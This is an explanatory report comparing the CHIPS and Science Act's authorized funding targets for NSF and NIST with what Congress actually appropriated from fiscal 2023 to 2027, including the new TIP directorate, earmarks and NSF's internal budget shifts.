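# The CHIPS and Science Act's funding targets for NSF and NIST, and what Congress appropriated

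## What did the CHIPS and Science Act promise NSF and NIST?

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed on August 9, 2022, is best known for paying companies to build semiconductor factories in the United States. A longer part of the law sets funding targets for federal science agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research outside medicine, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. NSF's targets total about $81 billion over fiscal years 2023 to 2027. (The federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.) By 2027, the targets would more than double NSF's annual budget from its 2022 level and raise NIST's by 86 percent.

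None of this was money yet. Congress had authorized the sums without appropriating them, and in the years that followed it appropriated far less.

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress funds most agencies in two steps. An authorization law creates or continues a program and can state how much Congress may later provide for it. The agency cannot commit federal money to the program until an appropriation law gives it the legal authority.

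The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation write the authorization bills for NSF and NIST. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the bills that provide the money, and each has a subcommittee that drafts a yearly Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* page, quoting the Congressional Budget Office, describes the authorizing committees' dollar figures as "guidance" to the appropriators.

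Congress can appropriate less than the authorized amount, and it can also fund a program whose authorization has expired. The requirement to authorize a program before funding it comes from House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, according to *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's in-house research agency. The funding history in CRS's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) shows no authorized amount for NSF from fiscal 2014 through fiscal 2022, yet Congress appropriated between $7.2 billion and $8.8 billion in each of those nine years.

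Appropriators must stay under a spending ceiling. In late 2022, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, was already tallying the first year's likely shortfall. Its *Congress May Miss CHIPS And Science Research Targets by Billions This December* explains that NSF and NIST need room in the budget at two levels. Congressional leaders first settle an overall spending total, the 302(a) allocation. Each Appropriations Committee then divides its total among twelve subcommittees, whose shares are called 302(b) allocations. The Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) subcommittee's share funds NSF and NIST, but also NASA, the FBI and the rest of the Justice Department, the Census Bureau and the weather service, so more money for one of them leaves less for the others.

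Meeting the Act's fiscal 2027 target for NSF in full would have required either a much larger allocation for the House CJS subcommittee or deep cuts to law enforcement. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves Numerous FY27 Subcommittee Allocations* lists $77.3 billion for CJS. The subcommittee put $24.4 billion into NASA and voted to cut NSF by 20 percent, as Legis1 reported. If it had kept the NASA figure and given NSF the Act's target of $18.9 billion, about $34 billion would have remained for everything else. The Justice and Commerce Departments alone had received roughly $48 billion the year before, based on the comparisons in *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations* (James, 2026).

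### The targets for NSF

Congress wrote the yearly sums into section 10303 of the *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act, Title III* (2022), the NSF portion of the CHIPS and Science Act. The table gives them in billions of dollars. The second column includes the amounts in the third, and the amounts in the last column are part of NSF's separate STEM education account.

| Fiscal year | NSF total | Research account | Technology directorate (TIP) | Fellowships and scholarships (section 10393) |
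|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 9.05 | 1.50 | 0.35 |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 12.05 | 3.35 | 0.80 |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 12.85 | 3.55 | 0.90 |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 13.80 | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| 2027 | 18.92 | 14.70 | 4.10 | 1.00 |
| Five years | 81.00 | 62.45 | 16.30 | 4.00 |

About two thirds of NSF's planned growth fell in the first two years. NSF had $8.8 billion in fiscal 2022, so the first target called for a 35 percent increase in one year, and the second called for another 32 percent. After that, the targets rise by 6 or 7 percent a year. If NSF's budget stayed flat, it would be almost $7 billion below the target by the second year.

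TIP is the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, a division that NSF set up in early 2022 and that the Act then wrote into law. Its line adds up to $16.3 billion. Yet the figure in wide use is $20 billion: it appears in NSF's *About the "CHIPS and Science Act"* and on the Senate Commerce Committee's page about the law. Neither page gives the sum behind the number, but the statute offers a good explanation. Section 10303 places $4.0 billion for fellowships, traineeships and scholarships under STEM education, outside the TIP line. Section 10393 then directs NSF to make those awards "acting through the Directorate", meaning TIP. Add the two and the total is $20.3 billion. (A further $125 million for entrepreneurial fellowships, which TIP also runs, would not change the rounding.)

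Both figures are defensible. TIP's own line in the research account is $16.3 billion, and the directorate was to hand out roughly $20 billion. The $81 billion already includes the $4 billion, so adding them would count the $4 billion twice.

### What the new directorate was for

NSF had built its reputation on basic research, which scientists pursue without a particular application in mind. But the Act directs NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) to support "use-inspired and translational research" (work that starts from a practical problem or carries a laboratory result toward a product), speed up the development of key technologies, and train more Americans to work in them.

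The funding target for NSF's new technology directorate was a compromise between the Senate and the House. Senator Chuck Schumer first proposed $100 billion over five years in 2019, when NSF's entire budget was about $8 billion a year. The Senate later passed a bill with $29 billion for the directorate, and the House countered with about $13 billion plus more growth for NSF's existing programs. *CHIPS and Science Act Enshrines Policy for New NSF Technology Directorate* (2022), from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, attributes the difference to the Senate's focus on competition with China and the House's desire to protect fundamental research. The final figure was $16.3 billion, much closer to the House's proposal.

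The House and Senate also merged their lists of priorities. NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) is to work on up to ten "key technology focus areas" and up to five national challenges, such as national security and climate change. The first of the ten areas is "artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances." The others include semiconductors and high-performance computing, quantum information science, robotics, biotechnology, cybersecurity and advanced energy. NSF's director must review the list every year and may add or drop areas.

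AI is first on the Act's list of focus areas, but the list doesn't include dollar figures. Congress instead set amounts within TIP's total by type of program. The largest, $6.5 billion over five years, was for Regional Innovation Engines, which are research coalitions tied to a particular region, and Translation Accelerators, which are partnerships meant to commercialize research. Another $3.1 billion was to help universities and nonprofits move inventions to market. Research and development awards in the focus areas were to get $1 billion, an average of $200 million a year across all ten fields. The Act also calls for TIP to work with NSF's other directorates on questions that affect the safety, security and social consequences of these technologies. That wording is broad enough to cover AI safety research but doesn't set a minimum for it.

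The director is also to carry out TIP's activities "subject to the availability of appropriated funds," a condition stated at the head of the list of those activities.

### The targets for NIST

NIST's targets are much smaller, about $9.7 billion over the five years. Sargent (2022), in *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a Congressional Research Service report from the month after the signing, set them beside the agency's 2022 budget. In billions of dollars:

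| Fiscal year | NIST total | Laboratory research | Industrial Technology Services | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (appropriated) | 1.23 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 2023 | 1.55 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 2024 | 1.65 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2025 | 2.04 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 2026 | 2.16 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 2027 | 2.28 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Most of the planned growth in NIST's funding was for manufacturing. The Industrial Technology Services account funds the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise smaller manufacturers, and Manufacturing USA, a group of research institutes. It was to grow more than fourfold, making up about 59 percent of the total increase. Funding for the laboratories, which do NIST's research, including its work on AI, was to grow by 51 percent. Construction funding was to stay flat at slightly below its 2022 level, although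 Congress later took considerable interest in NIST's buildings.

### The part of the Act that came with money

Congress could put money directly into the Act, and it did so for semiconductors. Sargent lists $39.0 billion in incentives for factories and $11.0 billion for semiconductor research and development. Three smaller funds bring the total to $52.7 billion: $2.0 billion for defense microelectronics, $0.5 billion for international supply-chain and communications security, and $0.2 billion for training workers. The Act set yearly installments through fiscal 2026 for the $50 billion for factories and research, including $24 billion for fiscal 2022, which had less than two months left. This money therefore did not have to compete with funding for agencies such as the FBI in the CJS bills.

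NIST administers the Commerce Department's $50 billion share, which funds semiconductor programs and does not count toward the laboratory targets in the table above. People often confuse the two, but headlines about tens of billions of dollars flowing through NIST refer to the semiconductor money.

The $0.2 billion for worker training went to NSF, in installments of $25 million to $50 million a year. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, complains in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that the Act authorized roughly $81 billion for the agency and "appropriated almost none of it." That is about right as a description of the Act itself. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *CHIPS and Science Act Summary* likewise calls the law "primarily an authorization bill" apart from its semiconductor funding.

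### What such targets had been worth before

Congress had set ambitious targets for NSF three times in the previous twenty years. Lawmakers gave similar reasons each time, mainly a worry that the United States was losing its technological lead. The table uses Congressional Research Service figures, in billions of dollars, to compare each law's final-year target with what NSF received.

| Law | Final year | Authorized | Provided | Share of target |
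|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Authorization Act of 2002 | 2007 | 9.84 | 5.89 | 60% |
| America COMPETES Act of 2007 | 2010 | 8.13 | 6.87 | 85% |
| America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 | 2013 | 8.30 | 6.88 | 83% |

Much of the apparent improvement after 2007 came from lower targets. Congress authorized $9.8 billion for fiscal 2007 and $6.6 billion for fiscal 2008, a third less.

Under all three laws, NSF also received a larger share of its target in the first year than in the last. The first-year share was 96 percent under the 2002 law, 93 percent under the 2007 law and 92 percent under the 2010 law. The targets then rose faster than the appropriations. Under the 2002 law, the target rose by $4.3 billion in four years, while the appropriation rose by less than $0.6 billion.

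Fiscal 2009 is the only year in the record when NSF's funding exceeded its target. The economic stimulus law gave NSF a one-time emergency payment of $3.0 billion that year, which brought its total to $9.5 billion against a target of $7.3 billion. Its regular appropriation was below target, as in the other years.

The two COMPETES laws also authorized increases for NIST's laboratory and construction accounts, at a pace that would double them in seven years under the first law and eleven under the second. Sargent found that appropriations for those accounts grew by only 42 percent in the ten years after 2006.

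Congress has sometimes funded NSF close to its authorized level. For fiscal 1998 to 2000, it authorized modest increases and appropriated within 3 percent of the target each year, slightly exceeding it in 2000. The large shortfalls came under plans to double NSF's budget. The 2022 Act was a plan of that kind, with a final target 2.1 times NSF's budget in the year of signing. The closest precedent is the 2002 law, which set a final target of 2.0 times the starting budget. NSF received 60 percent of that target.

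## How much did Congress provide, and why was it less?

The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $62.1 billion for NSF over fiscal years 2023 to 2026. Congress appropriated $36.7 billion, about $25 billion less. The annual shortfall grew from $2.0 billion in 2023 to $6.6 billion in 2024, $7.6 billion in 2025 and $9.1 billion in 2026. NIST seems to have come closer to its funding targets, but much of the money in its budget was for other institutions.

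### NSF, year by year

The table is in billions of dollars. The Senate and House columns, which begin with fiscal 2025, show the amounts in the appropriations committees' bills.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | President's request | Senate committee | House committee | Enacted | Enacted as share of authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 10.49 | – | – | 9.88 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 11.32 | – | – | 9.06 | 58% |
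| 2025 | 16.71 | 10.18 | 9.55 | 9.26 | 9.06 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 3.90 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 8.75 | 49% |
| 2027 | 18.92 | 3.96 | 8.80 (draft) | 7.00 | unfinished | – |

If Congress had frozen NSF's budget at its 2022 level, the agency would have received $35.4 billion over the four completed years. Congress gave it $1.4 billion more than that. The Act had planned for $26.7 billion more than the frozen level, so Congress provided about 5 percent of the planned growth.

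Inflation more than offset that 5 percent increase. The Congressional Research Service found that NSF's regular funding, in constant dollars, peaked in fiscal 2020 and then fell slightly each year. By fiscal 2025 it was only $195 million above its 2003 level.

No president asked for the full amount either. The Biden administration's request for fiscal 2024, the first it wrote after the Act became law, was 72 percent of the target. The next year it requested $1.1 billion less, even though the target had risen by the same amount.

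In fiscal 2020 alone, NSF turned down more than 4,000 proposals that reviewers had rated "Very Good" or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. Funding them would have cost $3.9 billion, so a lack of good projects doesn't explain the shortfall.

### A one-time billion in fiscal 2023

NSF came closest to its target in fiscal 2023, the first year, because Congress gave it about $1 billion in one-time money. Lawmakers provided this when they finished that year's spending bills in late December 2022, using a supplemental appropriation, which is money added to the regular yearly bill. The supplement accounted for NSF's entire increase, since the regular appropriation stayed at its 2022 level of $8.84 billion. Ambrose (2023), in *Science Budgets for 2023 Fall Short of CHIPS Act Ambitions*, reads the extra billion as a sign that the Act had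 some influence.

The 2023 supplement was gone a year later, and appropriators would have had to add another billion dollars to the regular bill to keep NSF's total from falling. They added about a fifth of that. NSF's total fell by more than $800 million, or 8 percent, in the year when the Act called for its largest increase. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* describes the supplement as a rescue that Congress could not repeat.

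### The spending caps of fiscal 2024 and 2025

Congress had meanwhile made large increases much harder. In June 2023 it ended a standoff over the federal debt limit by passing the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which capped total discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress sets each year) for fiscal 2024 and 2025. The law set no separate limit for NSF, but the overall cap held down the amount available for the CJS bill. To meet the 2024 target, appropriators would have had to add $5.8 billion to NSF's budget and take nearly all of it from other programs under the cap.

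One way around the caps was to label spending as an emergency. Patty Murray, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in July 2024 that the caps were too tight. AIP reported that her committee planned to add $13.5 billion in emergency money to the nondefense budget for fiscal 2025.

The Senate's fiscal year 2025 bill offered NSF more than the House bill only because it included emergency money. The Senate bill had $9.55 billion for the agency and the House bill had $9.26 billion, but $973 million of the Senate figure was emergency funding, according to a table in the American Educational Research Association's *House and Senate Move Forward on FY 2025 Appropriations Process*. Without that funding, the Senate figure would have been $8.58 billion.

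The House bill raised NSF's research account by 5 percent but cut STEM education by 15 percent. The Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024) called the funding picture "mixed" for that reason.

Neither bill became law. In March 2025 Congress instead passed a continuing resolution that kept agencies at roughly their 2024 levels for the rest of the fiscal year. NSF did not get the increases that both committees had proposed. Its target under the Act rose by another $1.1 billion, so the gap widened by that amount.

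### From growth to defense

In his first budget request after returning to office, President Trump asked for $3.9 billion for NSF for fiscal 2026, a cut of 57 percent. The White House and both chambers had previously disagreed about how much to add, but NSF's supporters in Congress were now trying to prevent a cut, and a flat budget counted as a success.

The Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion, almost the same as the year before. The House committee proposed $7.0 billion, a 23 percent cut but still far more than the President wanted. In January 2026 Congress settled on $8.75 billion, much closer to the Senate committee's proposal. ExecutiveGov reported that the final bill passed the House 397 to 28.

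Of the five big research agencies covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), NSF received the largest percentage increase over the President's request, at 124 percent. Yet 2026 was also the first year under the Act in which NSF received less than half of its authorized level. The debt-ceiling caps had expired by then, so they can't explain that year's shortfall.

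Congress preserved most of NSF's grant money, but it accepted one of the White House's proposed cuts in full. NSF's operations budget, which pays the employees who handle the grants, fell by about a fifth, from $448 million to $355 million. The Senate committee had proposed $444 million.

### The unfinished bill for fiscal 2027

The President asked for $3.96 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027. At that level, NSF expects to fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing.

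The House Appropriations Committee again proposed $7.0 billion for NSF. It had slightly less to divide than in 2026. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* shows a $670 million drop in total CJS funding. But the proposed cut to NSF was $1.75 billion, more than twice that drop, so the committee was also moving money from NSF to other agencies.

House Republicans wrote that bill without Democratic support, whereas Senate appropriators have usually worked across party lines, according to the AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*. The Senate committee's draft, released on November 12, 2026, would provide $8.8 billion for NSF, about $50 million more than in 2026. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, calls this increase modest, and it is too small to keep up with inflation.

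The Senate had more money to allocate. Its draft totals $81.1 billion, about $3 billion above the 2026 law, and NSF would get less than 2 percent of the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* mentions "limited resources" and competing priorities. One such priority is the 2030 census, for which the committee added substantial funds.

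The Senate draft would give NSF 47 percent of its authorized level for 2027, and the House bill would give it 37 percent. Over the Act's five years, NSF would receive about $35 billion less than authorized under the Senate draft, or $37 billion less under the House bill.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed either version. The Senate text was a draft for the committee to debate and amend, and a continuing resolution was funding the agencies until December 11.

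### NIST's total and its earmarks

NIST's budget includes large earmarks, which pay for projects that individual members of Congress request for their states or districts. APS News (2026) says Congress often uses NIST's budget line "to store earmark funding." Most of the fiscal 2023 earmarks were for university projects. They included $45 million for a water-research computing facility at the University of Alabama and $28 million for a cancer research building at the University of Kansas, according to AIP's *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023). NIST has to oversee such projects, but many have little to do with its own work.

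The next table separates the earmarks from the rest, in billions of dollars. The figures for fiscal 2024 to 2026 come from NIST's budget office. Gates and Szakal (2026) presented them to the agency's advisory committee in *NIST Budget Update*.

| Fiscal year | NIST authorized | Enacted total | Earmarks | Enacted without earmarks | Laboratories authorized | Laboratories enacted, without earmarks |
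|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 0.98 | about 0.9 |
| 2024 | 1.65 | 1.46 | 0.30 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 2025 | 2.04 | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 2026 | 2.16 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.84 |

NIST's total funding was about $100 million above the authorized level in fiscal 2023 but fell short in later years. Without earmarks, the fiscal 2023 amount was 19 percent below the target. Over the four years, NIST received about $1.3 billion less than authorized, or $2.6 billion less excluding earmarks.

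NIST's total appropriation can be misleading. In fiscal 2026 it rose by 60 percent, from $1,157 million to $1,847 million, while funding for NIST's laboratories fell by $13 million. Earmarks made up $663 million of the total. They included $258 million for construction at other institutions, about twice the $128 million provided to maintain and repair NIST's own buildings. NIST had estimated its repair backlog at $834 million a few years earlier.

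NIST's laboratories received 70 percent of their authorized funding in 2026, and its manufacturing programs received a much smaller share. Congress gave the manufacturing programs $212 million in each of the four years (plus a small supplement in 2023), although their target had risen to $760 million by 2026. Their gap accounted for more than half of NIST's total shortfall that year.

Earmarks also make proposed cuts hard to compare. The President's fiscal 2027 request for NIST is $854 million, which is 54 percent below the 2026 total but 28 percent below that total without earmarks. The 28 percent figure better indicates how the cut would affect NIST's programs.

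### Where the two chambers stood on NIST

The House and Senate disagreed more about NIST's laboratories than their totals suggest. NIST's fiscal 2026 request would have cut laboratory programs by $150 million, to $707 million (NIST, 2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected that cut and proposed $1.6 billion for the agency. The House committee proposed $1.28 billion, MeriTalk reported, including nearly $273 million for earmarks. If all the earmarks were in the research account, as they are in the House's 2027 bill, the House proposal would have given the laboratories the $707 million that the President wanted.

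The final law provided more than either chamber had proposed, probably because it combined the House's earmarks with the Senate's.

The House bill for fiscal 2027 would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the President requested. Gates and Szakal list another $275 million in earmarks in the same account, for a total of $1 billion. The House also kept $175 million for the network of centers that advises smaller manufacturers, which the President wanted to close.

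The Senate's figure for 2027 is harder to interpret because the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST without a breakdown or any mention of earmarks. That is a little below the $1.18 billion that NIST's own programs received in 2026, and the cut to those programs would be deeper if the figure includes earmarks. It is also less than half of the $2.28 billion that the Act authorized.

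### Money appropriated but not spent

Agencies don't always get to spend what Congress appropriates. In March 2025, nine days after signing the continuing resolution, President Trump canceled $234 million of NSF's funding for that year, which was the agency's whole budget for building major research facilities.

Trump could block the $234 million because Congress had labeled it emergency spending, which becomes available only if the President agrees that it is for an emergency. Congress had used the label for NSF's construction account in fiscal 2024, which helped appropriators get around the caps, and the continuing resolution carried it over into 2025. Trump said that Congress had "improperly designated" the money. Without it, NSF's 2025 budget was $8.83 billion, or 53 percent of the authorized level.

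NSF committed most of its remaining money in fiscal 2025 but made fewer new grants than in 2024. The journal *Science* calculated that the agency put about $8.17 billion into grants, fellowships and other awards, roughly as much as the year before, according to a summary on the news site Briefly.

In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service described spending of that year's money as "in flux" because of reported grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts. NSF had reportedly lost about a third of its staff between January and July 2025. An August 2025 executive order added a review of grants by senior political appointees. On April 25, 2026, the President dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which approves NSF's largest awards. The House Science Committee found every seat still empty in early July. In mid-June, almost five months after Congress finished the 2026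 bill, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending the money.

Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected to a rule proposed by the White House budget office that she said would politicize grantmaking. The continuing resolution that became law on September 2, 2026 blocks the rule, according to a statement from Collins quoted by the University of Washington. In November, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, warned that negotiators had yet to settle whether the final 2027 law would include similar protections.

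## Was it a broken promise?

Critics say that Congress authorized far more for NSF than it provided, and the budget figures fully support this. A harsher accusation is that the Act gave NSF new duties without paying for them, which forced the agency to take money from research it already funded, but the figures support only part of that claim.

### Who made the charge

The complaints began in the Act's first year. In May 2023, Brookings' *The bold vision of the CHIPS and Science Act* counted a shortfall of $2.7 billion across NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science, and urged leaders to deliver on the law's commitments, "all of them." The essay drew on a funding update by the Federation of American Scientists, which also republished the essay. A year later, the Federation put the gap at more than $8 billion. The Federation argues for larger science budgets, so its reports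 are advocacy, but its figure for NSF's first-year gap matches the amounts in the statute and the spending law.

FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* reported that members of Congress also objected to the fiscal 2024 cut. Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, said Republicans had handed America's competitive edge to China. Her colleague Haley Stevens called the cuts a "self-inflicted wound." Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, said only that he was disappointed. All three sat on the committee, which writes NSF's authorization bills, so they were defending its own targets.

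Universities had a more direct interest because they receive about 80 percent of NSF's research and education money. Mark Becker, president of the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities, called President Biden's fiscal 2025 request "a retreat from the bold vision" of the Act. The Association of American Universities posted a Federation of American Scientists update on its website.

Joel Widder made the harsher accusation in two papers in September and December 2026. He counts himself among those who "have spent careers making the case for the agency."

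### Did Congress owe NSF the money?

Legally, no. Even the Brookings essay, which refers to the government's "bold promises," concedes that authorizations "are not actual funding."

NSF's supporters also had a historical reason for doubt. Widder counts four plans in twenty years to double the agency's budget, none of which succeeded. He calls the pattern "political anesthesia," because everyone feels good about the authorization and nobody notices that the money never came. This history is a weak defense of Congress, since Congress was repeating an offer that experienced people had learned to ignore.

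Lucas replied that lawmakers had to make "difficult decisions" in a tight fiscal environment. Matt Hourihan of the Federation of American Scientists similarly attributed Biden's low fiscal 2025 request to the spending caps. But the caps covered only two of the four years, and Lofgren and Stevens blamed the tight budget on the Republicans who had pushed for cuts.

The lawmakers changed too. In March 2022, before the Act passed, Social Science Space's *NSF Adding New Technology Directorate But Not New Funding* (2022) noted that a Republican victory in that year's midterm elections might affect money for the new technology directorate. One Congress can't commit the next to a spending level. House appropriators have since proposed $7.0 billion for NSF two years in a row, so they evidently don't feel bound by the Act's targets of $18 billion and $19 billion.

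The Senate Appropriations Committee has a better record. It rejected the deep cuts the President proposed, first in its 2026 bill and again in its 2027 draft. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) calls the 2026 outcome for NSF "a significant win." COSSA, which lobbies for social scientists, was comparing that outcome with the White House's request.

Widder goes further and says the appropriations committees "never stopped defending" the agency. That is hard to accept of the House committee, whose proposals were for $7.0 billion. The Senate committee defended a roughly flat budget, which was far short of doubling it.

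Congress fell $25 billion short of the targets but never made a legal commitment to meet them, so "missed target" describes the milder accusation more fairly than "broken promise" does.

### Widder's stronger claim

Widder is less interested in the size of the gap than in the duties Congress placed on NSF. In his September paper, he argues that each authorization law since 2007 turned some of NSF's discretion into a legal duty, and that "the obligations showed up whether or not the money did." Widder (2026) applied the argument to TIP, the new technology directorate, in *IMHO* in December. He writes that the Act promised NSF a new mission and new money, but "only the mission showed up," and that the older research directorates paid for it.

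The duties may not have been so rigid. The Act makes TIP's activities subject to the availability of appropriated funds, and NSF has used that latitude. According to Barfield's *The National Science Foundation* (2024), NSF's director announced in 2024 that TIP would concentrate on four technology areas, instead of the Act's ten, for three years, and the agency cited budget constraints.

Other duties went mostly or entirely unfunded. The Federation of American Scientists found that by 2024, NSF's entrepreneurial fellowships had received $10 million of an authorized $125 million. A planned group of education research centers had received nothing.

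TIP also wasn't entirely the Act's creation. NSF launched it five months before the signing and presented it as a "cross-cutting platform" for moving ideas out of the other directorates, as AIP reported at the time. Its first programs came from elsewhere in the agency, which valued them at $369 million in 2021, so that amount of TIP's budget was existing spending under a new name. In fiscal 2024, $252 million of TIP's $618 million also went to small businesses under a separate legal requirement, according to NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*.

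### What TIP received

The table compares TIP's budget with its targets, in millions of dollars. The 2025 figure is what NSF committed that year, and the 2026 figure is from the agency's spending plan.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | TIP budget | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,500 | about 880 | 59% |
| 2024 | 3,350 | 618 | 18% |
| 2025 | 3,550 | 676 | 19% |
| 2026 | 3,800 | 901 | 24% |

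TIP grew by 144 percent between 2021 and 2026, but it fell further behind its targets than the rest of NSF's research did. The rest of the research account is getting about 63 percent of its authorized level in fiscal 2026.

NSF's leaders made much of the early choice about how to divide the money. Congress has usually given the agency a single sum for research and let it decide how much each directorate gets, and members of both parties have defended that practice, according to AIP. When Congress added about $1 billion in fiscal 2023, NSF decided to put roughly half of it into TIP (Ambrose 2023). Lawmakers had intended some of the extra money for TIP. The older directorates' budgets grew 3 to 5 percent over two years (10 percent for the smallest), less than inflation.

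The next year fits Widder's theory poorly, as he acknowledges. In fiscal 2024, NSF's total budget fell by 8 percent and TIP's fell by about 30 percent. A House Science Committee staffer told FedScoop that the directorate was in "starvation mode." If NSF had to fund TIP's legal duties first, TIP should have been the last thing the agency cut.

Widder finds that funding for the six older directorates (biology, computing, engineering, geosciences, mathematical and physical sciences, and social sciences) is down 17 percent since 2021 and 16 percent since 2024. In dollar terms, they lost only about 1 percent from 2021 to 2024, so nearly all of the decline came after 2024.

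Inflation did hurt the older directorates. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that their purchasing power would drop by more than $1 billion from 2021 to 2024 if NSF spread the 2024 cut evenly. TIP's budget grew by about $250 million over the same period. Giving all of that growth to the older directorates would have made up roughly a quarter of the estimated loss.

### Where the money went in fiscal 2026

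For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the research account $7,176.5 million, the same amount as in 2024. COSSA reports a 14 percent cut to the account, but its starting figure includes STEM education, which has a separate appropriation.

Within that flat total, Widder finds that TIP gained $283 million and the six older directorates lost $860 million. These figures can be checked against NSF's 2024 plan and the 2026 estimates that the White House (2026) published in April. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

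| Part of the research account | 2024 plan | 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 790 | 598 | −24% |
| Computing | 989 | 1,004 | +1% |
| Engineering | 741 | 615 | −17% |
| Geosciences, without polar programs | 1,017 | 765 | −25% |
| Mathematical and physical sciences | 1,554 | 1,324 | −15% |
| Social sciences | 290 | 154 | −47% |
| **Six older directorates** | **5,382** | **4,460** | **−17%** |
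| TIP | 618 | 898 | +45% |
| Integrative Activities | 430 | 801 | +86% |
| Polar programs | 560 | 787 | +41% |
| Mission support | 126 | 223 | +77% |

The two sets of figures aren't perfectly comparable, since the 2026 column includes a little money carried over from the year before, but they still confirm the scale of the loss. The April estimates put it at about $920 million, somewhat more than Widder's figure, which comes from a later NSF plan.

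Integrative Activities, a budget line for team science, research infrastructure and "emerging national research priorities," gained about $370 million, more than TIP did. Widder acknowledges that TIP's gain covers only a third of what the older directorates lost, but says TIP is the only directorate that "gained a dime." That is true only because Integrative Activities and polar programs, which also gained, are not directorates in their own right.

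### The 5 percent limit

Congress had tried to prevent a shift like this. In the report accompanying the 2026 spending bill, it told NSF to distribute the money equitably and said that "no directorate shall receive more than a 5 percent reduction" from its 2024 level. COSSA, which represents the social sciences, an obvious target for cuts, credited the wording to advocacy by scientists. Report language like this tells an agency what Congress intends, but it usually isn't legally binding.

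Widder says all six older directorates are cut by more than the limit allows. The official April estimates put computing slightly above its 2024 level, although Widder's later plan shows a cut larger than the limit. Whether geosciences is within the limit depends on whether polar programs are counted as part of it. NSF's own table includes them, and on that basis the April estimates show a drop of less than 2 percent. The cuts to the other four far exceed the limit whichever figures are used.

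A 5 percent cut to all six directorates would have freed about $270 million, almost exactly what TIP gained. So NSF could have given TIP nearly all of its increase while staying within the limit Congress set. The rest of the money the directorates lost, close to $600 million by Widder's figures, went to other purposes.

### X-Labs and the unspent billion

Some of the missing money may have been meant for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion program that TIP launched in May 2026. NSF plans to give perhaps half a dozen teams up to $300 million each over six years. The awards are contracts with milestones and are not subject to the rules for ordinary NSF grants. NSF has called for work on AI for physical systems as one of the program's topics. Widder notes that the 2026 appropriation does not mention the program.

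The evidence linking NSF's cuts in basic research to X-Labs comes from unnamed people. In June 2026, Mervis's *Science* article *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* reported that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic research programs by 20 to 30 percent or more. An internal memo confirmed a 30 percent cut in one unit with a budget of about $260 million. Mervis's sources said they suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, and the agency declined to comment.

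X-Labs may not fully explain the older directorates' loss. Spread over six years, it would cost about $250 million a year, much less than they lost. NSF could be setting aside several years of payments at once, which would use more of the 2026 budget, but that is a guess. The White House's April estimates also showed most of the cuts a month before X-Labs launched.

According to a second account, NSF put $1 billion of its 2026 budget into a central fund that its core programs couldn't use (Wen, 2026, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Nature*). An unnamed employee said most of the money was for a program of major research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. *Nature* expected about 6,100 new grants for the year, 46 percent below the 2021–2024 average and the lowest number in more than 40 years. NSF's spokesperson said the agency was concentrating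 on longer and larger awards, but did not directly answer the question about the withheld money.

NSF also now mostly pays the full cost of a new grant at the start instead of in yearly installments, so the same budget funds fewer new grants in the first year. As a result, the number of new grants has fallen more sharply than NSF's funding.

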